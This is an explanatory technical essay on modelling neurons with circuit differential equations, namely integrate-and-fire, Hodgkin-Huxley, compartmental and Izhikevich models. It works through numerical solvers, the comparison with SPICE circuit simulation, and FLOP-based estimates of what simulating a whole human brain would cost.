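# Simulating Neurons as Smooth Differential-Equation Circuits, and What It Implies for the Cost of Brain Simulation

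## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

Neuroscientists describe the electrical behaviour of a neuron, or nerve cell, with the equations of a circuit that contains capacitors, batteries and variable resistors. Computers routinely solve such equations, so some writers conclude that simulating a neuron takes little computation, and that simulating a brain is mainly a matter of repeating that computation for every cell. Others answer that detailed simulations still take a great deal of computation and may still leave out processes that matter. The question is whether a brain takes little computation to simulate if its neurons obey circuit equations.

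### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and an axon, a long fibre that carries signals away. The far end of the axon splits into many terminals. A synapse is the junction where a terminal meets another cell, usually on one of its dendrites.

A thin membrane encloses each neuron. Pumps in the membrane keep the concentrations of ions (electrically charged atoms such as sodium and potassium) different on its two sides, and this difference produces a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through when open. If the membrane potential rises past a threshold, a set of voltage-sensitive channels opens, ions rush in, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse is called a spike,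 or action potential. *Neurons, Dynamics and Computation* (Hopfield, 1994) gives a threshold of about −50 millivolts and says the voltage drops to about −70 millivolts after the spike.

The spike runs down the axon to the terminals, where it lets in calcium. The calcium can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the narrow gap at the synapse and opens ion channels on the receiving cell. This moves that cell's membrane potential slightly towards or away from its threshold. Modellers usually represent the expected size of that effect with one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse.

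An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly as many other cells. Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), uses a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or an average of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

Firing rates are harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and even those may be too high, because electrodes tend to detect the most active cells. Energy use provides a separate check. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie estimated a rate of 0.16 per second for the cortex. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike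 per second. Across all synapses, that gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second.

### How a computer follows a neuron

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate at which quantities are changing, based on their present values. A solver has to work out their later values from the equation, as in the example of a leaking capacitor.

The cell membrane is a poor conductor less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre thick, with a conducting fluid on either side, so it stores charge as a capacitor does. Its open channels let some of the charge leak away, as a resistor would. Hopfield writes the resulting equation for a compact neuron, away from its spikes, as

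C du/dt = −(u − u₀)/R + i(t)

where u is the membrane potential, C the capacitance, R the resistance, u₀ the resting voltage to which the cell drifts when left alone, and i(t) the current flowing in. The first term on the right is the leak, which grows as the voltage moves away from rest.

Take round numbers for illustration: a resistance of 100 megohms, a capacitance of 100 picofarads, a resting voltage of −70 millivolts and a steady current of 0.3 nanoamperes. The current alone would raise the voltage by 3 millivolts every millisecond. The leak pulls it back, each millisecond, by a tenth of its distance from rest. A computer starting at −70 finds a rate of change of 3 millivolts per millisecond, assumes that this rate will hold for the next millisecond, and arrives at −67. There the leak amounts to 0.3, so the rate is 2.7 and the next value is −64.3. Mathematicians call this procedure Euler's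 method, and the interval of simulated time that the solver covers in one update is the time step. Shorter steps follow the true curve more closely:

| Simulated time | Steps of 1 ms | Steps of 0.1 ms | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −70.00 mV | −70.00 mV | −70.00 mV |
| 1 ms | −67.00 mV | −67.13 mV | −67.15 mV |
| 5 ms | −57.71 mV | −58.15 mV | −58.20 mV |
| 10 ms | −50.46 mV | −50.98 mV | −51.04 mV |

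Taking ten times as many steps cuts the error at 10 milliseconds from about 0.6 millivolts to about 0.06. With either step size, the voltage passes −50 millivolts during the eleventh millisecond. The program then records a spike, resets the voltage to −70 and continues. This is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest neuron models in use. With a third of the current, the voltage would level off at −60 and the cell would never fire.

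Each update needs the result of the one before it, which makes the calculation tedious by hand. In *A personal view of the early development of computational neuroscience*, Moore recalls that further work with the first realistic neuron equations required an automatic computer that could store each result and use it to calculate the next.

An equation is smooth if its right-hand side can be differentiated repeatedly, with no jumps or corners. Smoothness matters because each step of a solver relies on the near future resembling the present, and a sudden jump breaks that assumption. The leaking capacitor's equation is smooth under a steady current. The reset after a spike is a jump, but the program applies it by rule and so can account for it.

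Computing work is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. In the example, each 1-millisecond update multiplies the old voltage by 0.9 and subtracts 4. That takes two FLOPs, so the program needs 2,000 FLOP/s to run in real time. Published counts for models of this class are a little higher. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich for 5 to 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond.

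At 2,000 FLOP/s each, 86 billion neurons need about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which on paper is the output of two V100 graphics processors. Carlsmith priced these chips at about $10,000 each in 2020. This compute estimate covers only a single voltage per cell under a constant current, and it excludes synapses.

Simulations often run slower than real time. The slowdown factor is the number of seconds of computer time needed to simulate one second of brain activity. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 run at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. Its slowdown factor was 120, so five minutes of brain activity would have taken about ten hours. A FLOP count alone would not predict such a figure, because processors also spend time waiting for data. According to the *State of Brain Emulation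 Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors, not raw processing power.

### The five premises

The case for cheap brain simulation needs all of the following.

1. **A neuron's electrical behaviour obeys circuit equations.** The leaking capacitor is the crudest version; the Hodgkin-Huxley equations of 1952, which also describe how the spike itself arises, are the classic one. See "The neuron as an electrical circuit" and "How the comparison with electronic circuits holds up".
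2. **Such equations are cheap to solve because they are smooth.** A solver can take fairly long steps without losing the true curve. See "What smoothness does for the cost of solving the equations".
3. **Modest accuracy is enough.** The brain is itself noisy, so a small numerical error should do no more harm than the disturbances that a living neuron already tolerates. See "How accurate the solution has to be".
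4. **The electrical equations include everything that matters.** Slow chemistry, gene activity and the brain's non-neuronal cells either have no bearing on what the brain does or fit into a few extra terms. See "How much of the neuron has to be modelled".
5. **The cost per neuron times the number of neurons is within reach of real machines.** See "What large brain simulations have cost" and "Estimates for a whole human brain".

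The premises are not independent. Every process that turns out to matter adds to the computation each neuron requires, so defending the fourth premise by putting more biology into the model makes the fifth harder to defend. Demanding more accuracy has a similar effect, since it usually means more steps. All five premises concern the computation needed to run an existing model. Building one is a separate problem, and Schons regards the shortage of biological data for setting a model's parameters as a bigger obstacle than computing power.

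No single canonical text states the whole argument, and its parts come from authors who were often writing about something else. The most nearly complete list of premises is in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They assume, among other things, that brain activity is computable, at least in the respects that affect behaviour; that the finer workings below some level of detail can be left out (scale separation); that scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them; and that a practically realizable computer can run the result. The last assumption overlaps with much of the argument's second and fifth premises, but Sandberg and Bostrom list it as an assumption rather than deriving it from the smoothness of the equations. They also point out that a process may be computable in principle without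 being feasible to compute.

The closest thing to a proof of the second premise is a computer science paper, *The Complexity of Analog Computation* (1986). In it, Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson showed that a digital computer can efficiently simulate machines that obey a class of well-behaved differential equations, but they were studying analog computers, not nerve cells. On the third premise, Sandberg and Bostrom remark that a model with errors smaller than the brain's own noise would be practically indistinguishable from one possible course of the original brain's activity.

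Support for the fourth premise is more scattered. In a passage from *Age of Em* quoted in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Robin Hanson argues that the brain's primary function is to turn input signals into state changes and output signals, and that evolution made it do this robustly. The online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* includes what one participant calls the standard argument for ignoring most of the brain's material, including gene regulation. That argument starts from the observation that cognitive reactions are fast. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it affects the signals that cell sends to others. This is looser than the fourth premise, because not all of those signals are electrical.

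### Simulating a brain and matching its abilities

Simulating a brain means following its own mechanisms, with equations that represent its parts, while matching its abilities means producing the right outputs for given inputs by any method. Schons compares the difference to flight. An aeroplane flies with jet engines and a metal frame instead of a bird's feathers and muscles. Similarly, a large language model can finish a sentence much as a person would, although its architecture is not the brain's.

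Carlsmith uses the brain as evidence for how much computing power is enough to match its abilities. An analogy is someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river where the only existing bridge is steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, the builder might learn that 100,000 are enough, but not the fewest that could span the river. Similarly, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. This is not an estimate of the minimum computing power for those tasks, or of the amount needed to copy the brain neuron by neuron.

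The computation needed to reproduce a brain's behaviour by simulating it is therefore an upper limit on the minimum needed to match the brain's abilities. Even if such a simulation took an enormous amount of computation, a quite different program might do the same tasks with far less. A program that does human work well is therefore no evidence that neurons take little computation to simulate, because it need not simulate any.

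Sandberg and Bostrom use "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causal workings of its target, and "simulation" for one that reproduces only the outward results. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would draw on the stored memory, or report that there was none. Most neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely, for any run of a model's equations, which is the sense used here.

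## The neuron as an electrical circuit

The leaking capacitor of the previous section has one fixed resistance and cannot produce a spike by itself. A real membrane contains many kinds of ion channel, most of which open and close as the voltage changes. The first premise is that circuit equations still describe such a membrane.

### From charge to a circuit

A capacitor of capacitance C with a voltage V across it holds a charge Q = CV. Charge cannot appear from nowhere, so the charge inside the cell changes only when current crosses the membrane or arrives from elsewhere. This gives

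C dV/dt = I − (the sum of the currents leaving through the channels)

where V is the membrane potential and I is any current that an electrode or a neighbouring part of the cell supplies. According to Dayan and Abbott (2000), in *Model Neurons I*, the capacitance is close to 1 microfarad per square centimetre of membrane in all neurons.

The ion gradients act as batteries. Potassium is more concentrated inside the cell, so it diffuses out through open potassium channels. Each departing ion takes a positive charge with it, and the growing negative voltage inside pulls potassium back. The two effects cancel at the equilibrium potential, which the Nernst equation gives as

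E = (RT/zF) ln([outside]/[inside])

Here z is the charge of the ion, and RT/F, a measure of thermal energy, is about 25 millivolts. If potassium is 20 times more concentrated inside the cell than outside, E is about −75 millivolts. Sodium is more concentrated outside, and its equilibrium potential is about +50 millivolts.

No net current flows through a channel when V equals E. Away from E, the current grows roughly in proportion to the difference, so it equals g(V − E), where g is the conductance, the inverse of resistance. A resistor in series with a battery of voltage E obeys the same formula. With one such branch for each type of channel, the result is the membrane equation:

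C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ)

The equation treats the batteries as constant, although every spike lets some sodium in and some potassium out. The error is small over short periods. Dayan and Abbott calculate that the surplus charge that produces a resting potential of −70 millivolts amounts to about a hundred-thousandth of the ions in a neuron. Over longer periods, the pumps have to restore the gradients.

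### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

The membrane equation does not specify how the conductances change. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured this in the giant axon of the squid, which is about half a millimetre thick, wide enough to hold an electrode. They published the resulting model in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current* (1952).

Their main technique was the voltage clamp, in which an amplifier injects whatever current is needed to hold the membrane at a chosen voltage. When V is constant, dV/dt is zero and the capacitor draws no current, so the injected current equals the current through the channels. Hodgkin and Huxley repeated the measurement with most of the sodium removed from the surrounding sea water to work out how much of the current sodium and potassium each carried. They then divided each current by its driving voltage, V − E, to get the conductance. Brown (2022),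 in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, infers from the numbering of the axons that only 19 of them supplied the data for the series of five papers.

When Hodgkin and Huxley stepped the voltage up, the potassium conductance rose with a delay, along an S-shaped curve. When they returned the voltage to rest, the conductance fell along a simple exponential. They reproduced both shapes by making the conductance proportional to n⁴, where n is a number between 0 and 1 that approaches a steady value exponentially. One can picture a channel with four independent gates, each open with probability n, that conducts only when all four are open. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted the delay better, but they judged that the improvement was not worth the added complication.

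Hodgkin and Huxley then found the steady value and the time constant of n at each voltage. In one axon, a step of 26 millivolts raised the potassium conductance to 6.84 millisiemens per square centimetre, against an estimated maximum of 24.31. The fourth root of that ratio is 0.728, which is the steady value of n. A time constant of 3.8 milliseconds gave the best fit to the conductance curve. The opening rate is therefore 0.728/3.8, or 0.192 per millisecond, and the closing rate is 0.272/3.8, or 0.072. They plotted such rates against voltage and fitted simple formulas to the points.

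The sodium conductance rises quickly and then falls even if the voltage stays high, so it needed two variables. Activation, m, opens the channel, and inactivation, h, shuts it again as h falls towards zero. The complete model has four equations:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

dm/dt = α_m(1 − m) − β_m m

dh/dt = α_h(1 − h) − β_h h

dn/dt = α_n(1 − n) − β_n n

The last term of the first equation is a constant leak, mostly of chloride. In modern units and sign conventions, C is 1 microfarad per square centimetre. The maximum conductances g_Na, g_K and g_L are 120, 36 and 0.3 millisiemens per square centimetre, and the batteries E_Na, E_K and E_L are +50, −77 and −54.4 millivolts. The rates, per millisecond at 6.3 °C with V in millivolts, are:

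| Variable | α (rate of increase) | β (rate of decrease) |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0.1(V + 40) / (1 − exp(−(V + 40)/10)) | 4 exp(−(V + 65)/18) |
| h | 0.07 exp(−(V + 65)/20) | 1 / (1 + exp(−(V + 35)/10)) |
| n | 0.01(V + 55) / (1 − exp(−(V + 55)/10)) | 0.125 exp(−(V + 65)/80) |

All these numbers came from axons held at fixed voltages. When tested with the voltage free to change, the equations produced a spike without further adjustment. The calculated spike had nearly the right height, shape and duration. The equations also reproduced the threshold and the period after a spike when a second one is hard to trigger. The calculated speed of a spike travelling along the axon was 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 measured in the same fibre.

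The calculated spike had too sharp a peak, and the model exchanged too much potassium across the membrane, which Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain. They also warned that the equations were only "an empirical description" of the permeability changes, and that equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well. The model's success is therefore strong evidence that a circuit with voltage-dependent conductances can account for the spike, but much weaker evidence for any particular formula in the model.

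### One spike, step by step

WhyDoMath's *Brain Dynamics* points out that nobody has found a formula for the solution of these equations, so a spike has to be calculated step by step. Suppose that a brief shock lifts the membrane from its resting potential of −65 millivolts to −50, and that no current flows in afterwards. The equations then give approximately these values, with conductances in millisiemens per square centimetre:

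| Time after shock | V | m | h | n | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −50 mV | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 ms | −47 mV | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 ms | −9 mV | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 ms | +40 mV | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 ms | +5 mV | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 18 | 10 |
| 3.0 ms | −41 mV | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 4 | 12 |
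| 4.0 ms | −76 mV | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.69 | under 0.01 | 8 |
| 6.0 ms | −75 mV | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.54 | under 0.01 | 3 |

At first the voltage falls by about a millivolt, because the potassium and leak currents together exceed the sodium current. Meanwhile m rises towards its higher steady-state value at −50 millivolts. After about 0.2 milliseconds the sodium current exceeds the other two combined. Sodium entering the cell raises the voltage, which raises m, which lets in more sodium. This feedback raises the voltage from −47 to +40 millivolts in about 0.7 milliseconds.

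The voltage peaks below the sodium battery's +50 mV because the potassium and leak branches are still pulling it down. By then h has fallen to 0.34 and is still falling, so the sodium channels are shutting even though m is close to 1. The slower variable n is rising as the potassium channels open, and potassium leaving the cell brings the voltage down. The voltage falls past the resting potential and comes close to the potassium battery's −77 mV, since few other channels are open.

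The voltage stays low for several milliseconds while n falls and h recovers. According to Brown, a much stronger second shock to the model during this period triggers no spike if it arrives after 5 milliseconds and a reduced spike if it arrives after 6.

### How fast the equations move

If the conductances stayed fixed, the voltage would approach its balance point exponentially, with a time constant of C divided by the total conductance. At rest, the leak contributes 0.3 millisiemens per square centimetre, potassium about 0.37 and sodium about 0.01. The total of 0.68 gives a time constant of about 1.5 milliseconds. Many other neurons have fewer open channels at rest and so longer time constants. Dayan and Abbott give a typical range of 10 to 100 milliseconds.

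Near the peak of the spike, far more channels are open. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated peak conductances between 31 and 53 millisiemens per square centimetre, depending on conditions. The corresponding time constants are 0.032 and 0.019 milliseconds, roughly 45 to 80 times shorter than at rest.

The channel variables are slower than that. The time constant of m is 0.24 milliseconds at rest, about 0.5 milliseconds near −40 millivolts and 0.12 milliseconds at +40 millivolts. At rest, the time constants of n and h are 5.5 and 8.5 milliseconds. The speeds of the model's processes therefore differ by a factor of several hundred. Mathematicians call such equations stiff, and the section "What smoothness does for the cost of solving the equations" explains how stiffness affects a solver.

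### From a patch of membrane to a branching cell

The four equations assume that the voltage is the same everywhere in the cell, but it varies along a long, thin dendrite because the fluid inside resists current. Dayan and Abbott calculate that a piece of dendrite 100 micrometres long and 2 micrometres in radius has a resistance of about 8 megohms, so driving 1 nanoampere along it takes a voltage difference of about 8 millivolts.

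Charge conservation applies to each short slice of the dendrite as it did to the whole cell. The current along the fibre is proportional to the slope of the voltage, so a slice gains charge wherever more current enters at one end than leaves at the other. Dividing this gain by the slice's membrane area gives the cable equation:

C ∂V/∂t = (a/2R) ∂²V/∂x² − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ)

where x is distance along the fibre, a its radius and R the resistivity of the fluid inside. Because V now depends on both time and place, this is a partial differential equation. Hodgkin and Huxley considered it impracticable to solve directly. For the travelling spike they assumed a constant speed, which turned it into an ordinary differential equation, and tried different speeds until the calculated voltage returned to rest after the spike.

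Modern programs instead divide the cell into compartments, short pieces that each have a single voltage. For compartments of equal radius a and length L in an unbranched fibre, the equation for number j becomes

C dVⱼ/dt = −Σ gₖ(Vⱼ − Eₖ) + (a/2RL²)(Vⱼ₊₁ − Vⱼ) + (a/2RL²)(Vⱼ₋₁ − Vⱼ)

The last two terms are the axial currents from the two neighbours. A compartment where a branch splits in two has three neighbours and needs a third axial term. So a branching tree of any shape becomes a set of ODEs. In *Model Neurons II*, Dayan and Abbott join 100 compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels into an axon 1 micrometre in radius. A spike travels along it at 0.4 metres per second.

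Shorter compartments follow the voltage more accurately, but they also exchange charge faster. In a dendrite with a radius of 1 micrometre, a resistivity of 100 ohm-centimetres and a capacitance of 2 microfarads per square centimetre, a compartment 20 micrometres long evens out its voltage with its two neighbours in about 0.008 milliseconds. This is faster than any process in the squid's spike, and halving the length of the compartments cuts the time to a quarter.

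Cortical neurons also have more kinds of channel than the squid axon. According to Sterratt's textbook chapter, researchers have found many other types since 1952 and still describe them largely by Hodgkin and Huxley's method, fitting equations, often of the same form, to voltage-clamp recordings. Some potassium channels respond to calcium inside the cell as well as to voltage. A model with such channels needs an extra equation for the calcium concentration, a chemical quantity.

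A synapse adds one more current, g_syn(t)(V − E_syn). Its conductance, g_syn, rises when a spike arrives from the other cell and then fades. The battery voltage, E_syn, is above the spike threshold for excitatory synapses, often near 0 millivolts, and below it for inhibitory ones.

The NMDA receptor, a common type of excitatory receptor, is a special case. At low voltages magnesium ions block its pore, so it passes much current only if the neurotransmitter is present and the membrane is already well above rest. Modellers often multiply its conductance by a factor that Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens fitted to recordings in 1990:

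B(V) = 1 / (1 + ([Mg]/3.57) exp(−0.062V))

with the magnesium concentration in millimoles per litre. At a concentration of 1, the factor is 0.06 at −65 millivolts, 0.51 at −20 and 0.78 at 0. Current through the receptor raises the voltage and so removes more of the block. If enough neighbouring synapses are active, this feedback can produce a local pulse in the dendrite, called an NMDA spike.

### A detailed model of one cortical cell

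A detailed model combines many compartments with several kinds of channel. In *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells Capturing a Wide Range* (2011), Hay, Hill and colleagues built a widely used example, a model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, from recordings of adult rat cells. These large neurons have a dendrite that extends through all the layers of the cortex, and they carry much of the cortex's output to other parts of the brain.

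Hay and colleagues started from the traced shape of a real cell and divided it into about 200 compartments, each at most 20 micrometres long. They included ten active currents, all in the Hodgkin-Huxley form:

- two sodium currents, one brief and one persistent;
- four potassium currents that depend on voltage;
- one potassium current that depends on calcium;
- two calcium currents, with high and low voltage thresholds;
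- one mixed current, called I_h, that switches on when the voltage falls below rest.

The upper part of the dendrite has a "hot zone" between 685 and 885 micrometres from the cell body. In this zone, the density of low-threshold calcium channels is 100 times higher than elsewhere on that dendrite, and the density of high-threshold calcium channels is 10 times higher.

This zone gives the cell a second place to produce spikes. In one version of the model, a small synapse-like current in the upper dendrite raised the voltage by 14 millivolts there but by only 2.5 at the cell body. A short pulse at the cell body produced one ordinary spike, which also spread back into the dendrite. When the two inputs came 5 milliseconds apart, they set off a long calcium spike in the dendrite, and the cell body fired two more spikes. Recordings from real cells show the same behaviour. A model with a single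 voltage for the whole cell has no separate dendrite where this could happen.

The kinetics of the channels came from published experiments, but the channel densities were mostly unknown. Hay and colleagues left 22 parameters free and fitted them to measured features of the cells' firing with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate models and selects among them. A run took two to five days on hundreds of processor cores or more. Fitting only the interaction between dendrite and cell body gave 899 acceptable parameter sets, but models with these parameters were not guaranteed to respond correctly to a steady current. Fitting only the response to a steady current gave 52 acceptable sets, and one that they examined could not produce a calcium spike. They had to fit both kinds of data to get models that reproduced both behaviors.

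This supports the first premise, with qualifications. Circuit equations can reproduce the main firing patterns of a complicated cortical cell, but their constants must be determined separately, and quite different constants can fit the same recordings. Constants that work for one cell may also fail for another of the same type if its dendrites have a different shape.

Hay and colleagues deleted most of the axon from their model. They also did not fit NMDA spikes, because there was too little data on where the receptors sit. A later model, in *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration*, has dendrites that produce sodium, NMDA and calcium spikes, with an average of 2.16 excitatory and 0.22 inhibitory synapses per micrometre of dendrite. The section "How much of the neuron has to be modelled" covers whether a brain simulation needs such detail.

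### Simpler models

Modellers can also remove detail. A point neuron omits the cell's shape and uses a single voltage for the whole cell. The four-equation Hodgkin-Huxley model is already a point neuron, and simpler point neurons replace its ion channels with rules.

The leaky integrate-and-fire model, used in the earlier worked example, keeps only the capacitor and the leak. With τ for the product of resistance and capacitance, the membrane equation reduces to

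τ dV/dt = E_L − V + RI

with a reset from the threshold, V_th, to V_reset at each spike. Louis Lapicque proposed the basic model in 1907, long before anyone knew how spikes arise. Between spikes it has an exact solution. Under a steady current strong enough to make the cell fire, the interval between spikes is

T = τ ln((RI + E_L − V_reset) / (RI + E_L − V_th))

In the worked example, τ is 10 milliseconds, RI is 30 millivolts, and the threshold lies 20 millivolts above both rest and reset. The interval between spikes is 10 ln(30/10), or 11 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 91 times per second.

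Dayan and Abbott compare the model with a neuron in a cat's visual cortex. The model matches the interval between the first two spikes fairly well over a range of currents, but the real cell's firing then slows under constant input and the model's does not. They correct this by adding a potassium conductance that increases by a fixed amount at each spike and decays over about 100 milliseconds.

Eugene Izhikevich's model of 2003 uses two variables and can imitate many more firing patterns:

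dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

The model tracks the membrane potential, v, and a recovery variable, u, which represents the opening of potassium channels and the inactivation of sodium channels. The squared term makes v rise faster the higher it gets, which produces the upstroke of the spike. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program sets v to c and adds d to u. With a = 0.02, b = 0.2, c = −65 and d = 8, the model fires like a common type of cortical cell. It then has a resting potential of −70 millivolts and a second, unstable equilibrium at −50 millivolts. The four parameters do not correspond to measured conductances, so changing them is not equivalent to changing a particular channel in a real cell.

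### Where the equations are smooth

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations are smooth even during a spike. Their right-hand sides consist of products, powers and exponentials. The formulas for α_m and α_n become 0/0 at −40 and −55 millivolts respectively, but both functions are smooth if they are assigned their limits there, 1 and 0.1. In the spike tabulated above, the voltage rises steeply but continuously, at up to about 300 millivolts per millisecond.

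The threshold is also smooth. Gerstner and Kistler (2002), in *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, applied 1-millisecond current pulses to the model. A pulse of 7.0 microamperes per square centimetre triggered a full spike of about 100 millivolts, while one of 6.9 raised the voltage by less than 10 millivolts. Pulses between these two values produce a continuous range of intermediate responses, so the sharp threshold of the integrate-and-fire model is an approximation. The response is still sensitive to small changes in input, since an increase of less than 2 per cent was enough here to make the cell fire.

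Smoothness fails in several other places, in some cases because of how researchers fit their formulas. For one calcium channel, Dayan and Abbott give one formula for a time constant below −80 millivolts and another above. At −80 the first gives about 334 milliseconds and the second about 279, so the rate of change jumps there. A smooth curve through the same data would remove the jump.

Synaptic input causes jumps more often, because a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. In many models, the synaptic conductance rises instantly when a spike arrives and then decays exponentially. The voltage does not jump, because the capacitor takes time to charge, but its slope changes abruptly. If the conductance rises gradually instead, the voltage curve is smoother but still not perfectly smooth, because the rise begins at a definite moment.

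Recordings show that a single channel switches at random between open and closed, making its current jump. The smooth variables m, h and n describe averages over many channels. If half the channels in a patch are open on average and they act independently, the number open typically fluctuates around its average by one part in the square root of the total number of channels, which is 10 per cent for 100 channels and 0.1 per cent for a million. Dayan and Abbott put the total in a typical neuron at hundreds of thousands to millions, which justifies the smooth equations for most purposes. The approximation is worse in very thin fibres, where few channels share a stretch of membrane. The section "How accurate the solution has to be" covers how much computation including this noise would add.

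The reset in the simpler models is also a jump. It changes only the voltage in the leaky integrate-and-fire model, but both variables in Izhikevich's. The jump replaces the steepest part of the Hodgkin-Huxley solution, so the equations between spikes are easier to solve, but the program has to detect each threshold crossing. If it checks only at the end of each time step, it can record a spike almost a whole step late.

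## How the comparison with electronic circuits holds up

Electronic engineers routinely simulate circuits before manufacturing them, using equations of the same kind as the membrane equation. This is one reason to expect neurons to be easy to simulate too, although the computation needed to simulate an electronic circuit varies enormously with the circuit's size, its speed and the simulation's level of detail.

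### How a circuit simulator works

The standard program for simulating circuits is SPICE (Simulation Program with Integrated Circuit Emphasis), from the University of California, Berkeley. Laurence Nagel, one of its developers, lists an April 1973 memorandum he wrote with D. O. Pederson as the first paper about it. Engineers still use its descendants, such as the open-source Ngspice.

The user lists the components of a circuit and the nodes, or points where components join. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into a node add up to zero. This is the same conservation of charge that led to the membrane equation. The simulator sets up one such equation for each node. For a circuit of resistors and capacitors, Tang and Zhao (2025), in *Accelerating Transistor-Level Simulation of Integrated Circuits via Equivalence of RC Long-Chain Structures*, write the whole set as

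Gx + C dx/dt = b

where x is the list of node voltages, G holds the conductances, C holds the capacitances and b represents the outside inputs. With a single node, this is the leaking capacitor's equation.

Euler's method, as applied to that capacitor earlier, takes the rate of change from the voltage at the start of each step. SPICE takes implicit steps, which use the voltage at the end of the step. That voltage is still unknown, so the program has to solve an equation to find it. In the earlier example, the voltage's height above rest, x, changes by 3 − 0.1x millivolts per millisecond. An implicit step of length Δt therefore solves

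x_new = x_old + Δt(3 − 0.1 x_new)

which gives x_new = (x_old + 3Δt)/(1 + 0.1Δt).

The implicit method's advantage appears with long steps. Suppose the cell has no threshold and the program takes steps of 50 milliseconds. Euler's method moves the voltage from −70 millivolts to +80 and then to −520. The implicit method gives −45 and then −40.8, close to the correct final value of −40. SPICE can also use the implicit trapezoidal method, which *SPICE-Q and Large-Scale Quantum Chip Production* (2026) gives as an example. The trapezoidal method averages the rates at the two ends of the step and is usually more accurate.

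Transistors complicate the calculation, because the current through a transistor is not proportional to the voltage across it. The simulator handles this with Newton's method. It guesses the voltages at the end of the step, replaces each transistor's curve with a straight line that touches it at the guess, and solves the resulting linear equations for a better guess. It repeats this until the voltages settle. Each repetition solves

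J Δx = −F(x)

where F(x) is the amount by which the currents at each node fail to balance, J is the matrix of its derivatives and Δx is the correction to the guess. Because the method relies on derivatives, it works best with smooth transistor models.

The matrix J has a row and a column for every node, but most of its entries are zero because each node connects to only a few components. One of Tang and Zhao's test circuits, which multiplies two 16-bit numbers, has 67,044 nodes. Its matrix has about 4.5 billion entries, but only 357,319 are nonzero, or about five per row. Programs for such sparse matrices store and process only those entries. The equations of a branching neuron are also sparse, because each compartment exchanges current only with its neighbours.

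### Neurons in SPICE

Neuroscientists have run neuron models in SPICE. Bunow, Segev and Fleshman (1985), in *Modeling the electrical behavior of anatomically complex neurons*, built the four Hodgkin-Huxley equations out of SPICE's circuit elements. They replaced the exponentials in the rate formulas with polynomials, which SPICE handled more efficiently. They checked the results against Hodgkin and Huxley's spikes, both for a membrane with a uniform voltage and for spikes travelling along an axon.

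The method also worked for more complicated shapes. Spikes in branched axons behaved as earlier calculations had predicted. Bunow and colleagues then modeled a motor neuron, a cell that drives muscle, with a realistic shape, an insulated axon and dendrites without active channels. They also simulated groups of dendritic spines, the small protrusions where many synapses sit.

A program written to simulate transistors can therefore simulate neurons without changing its basic method. This is good evidence that the two kinds of circuit are mathematically alike, but it does not show that either takes little computation to simulate.

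### Chips are fast and neurons are slow

Small electronic circuits are practical to simulate. In *EEspice* (2026), Bao and Chitnis simulated a 1,792-transistor circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. Simulating its response to a pulse on one input took about 50,000 Newton iterations and 29 seconds on a 64-core workstation, compared with 33 seconds for the simulator Ngspice.

Simulation time rises steeply for larger circuits, and wiring adds a great deal to it. Tang and Zhao cite earlier tests in which a circuit with about 200,000 transistors and 10,000 resistors and capacitors took 2,400 seconds to simulate. A circuit with only 50,000 transistors but a million resistors and capacitors took 23,000 seconds, or more than six hours. According to Tang and Zhao, industrial simulations can take weeks or months.

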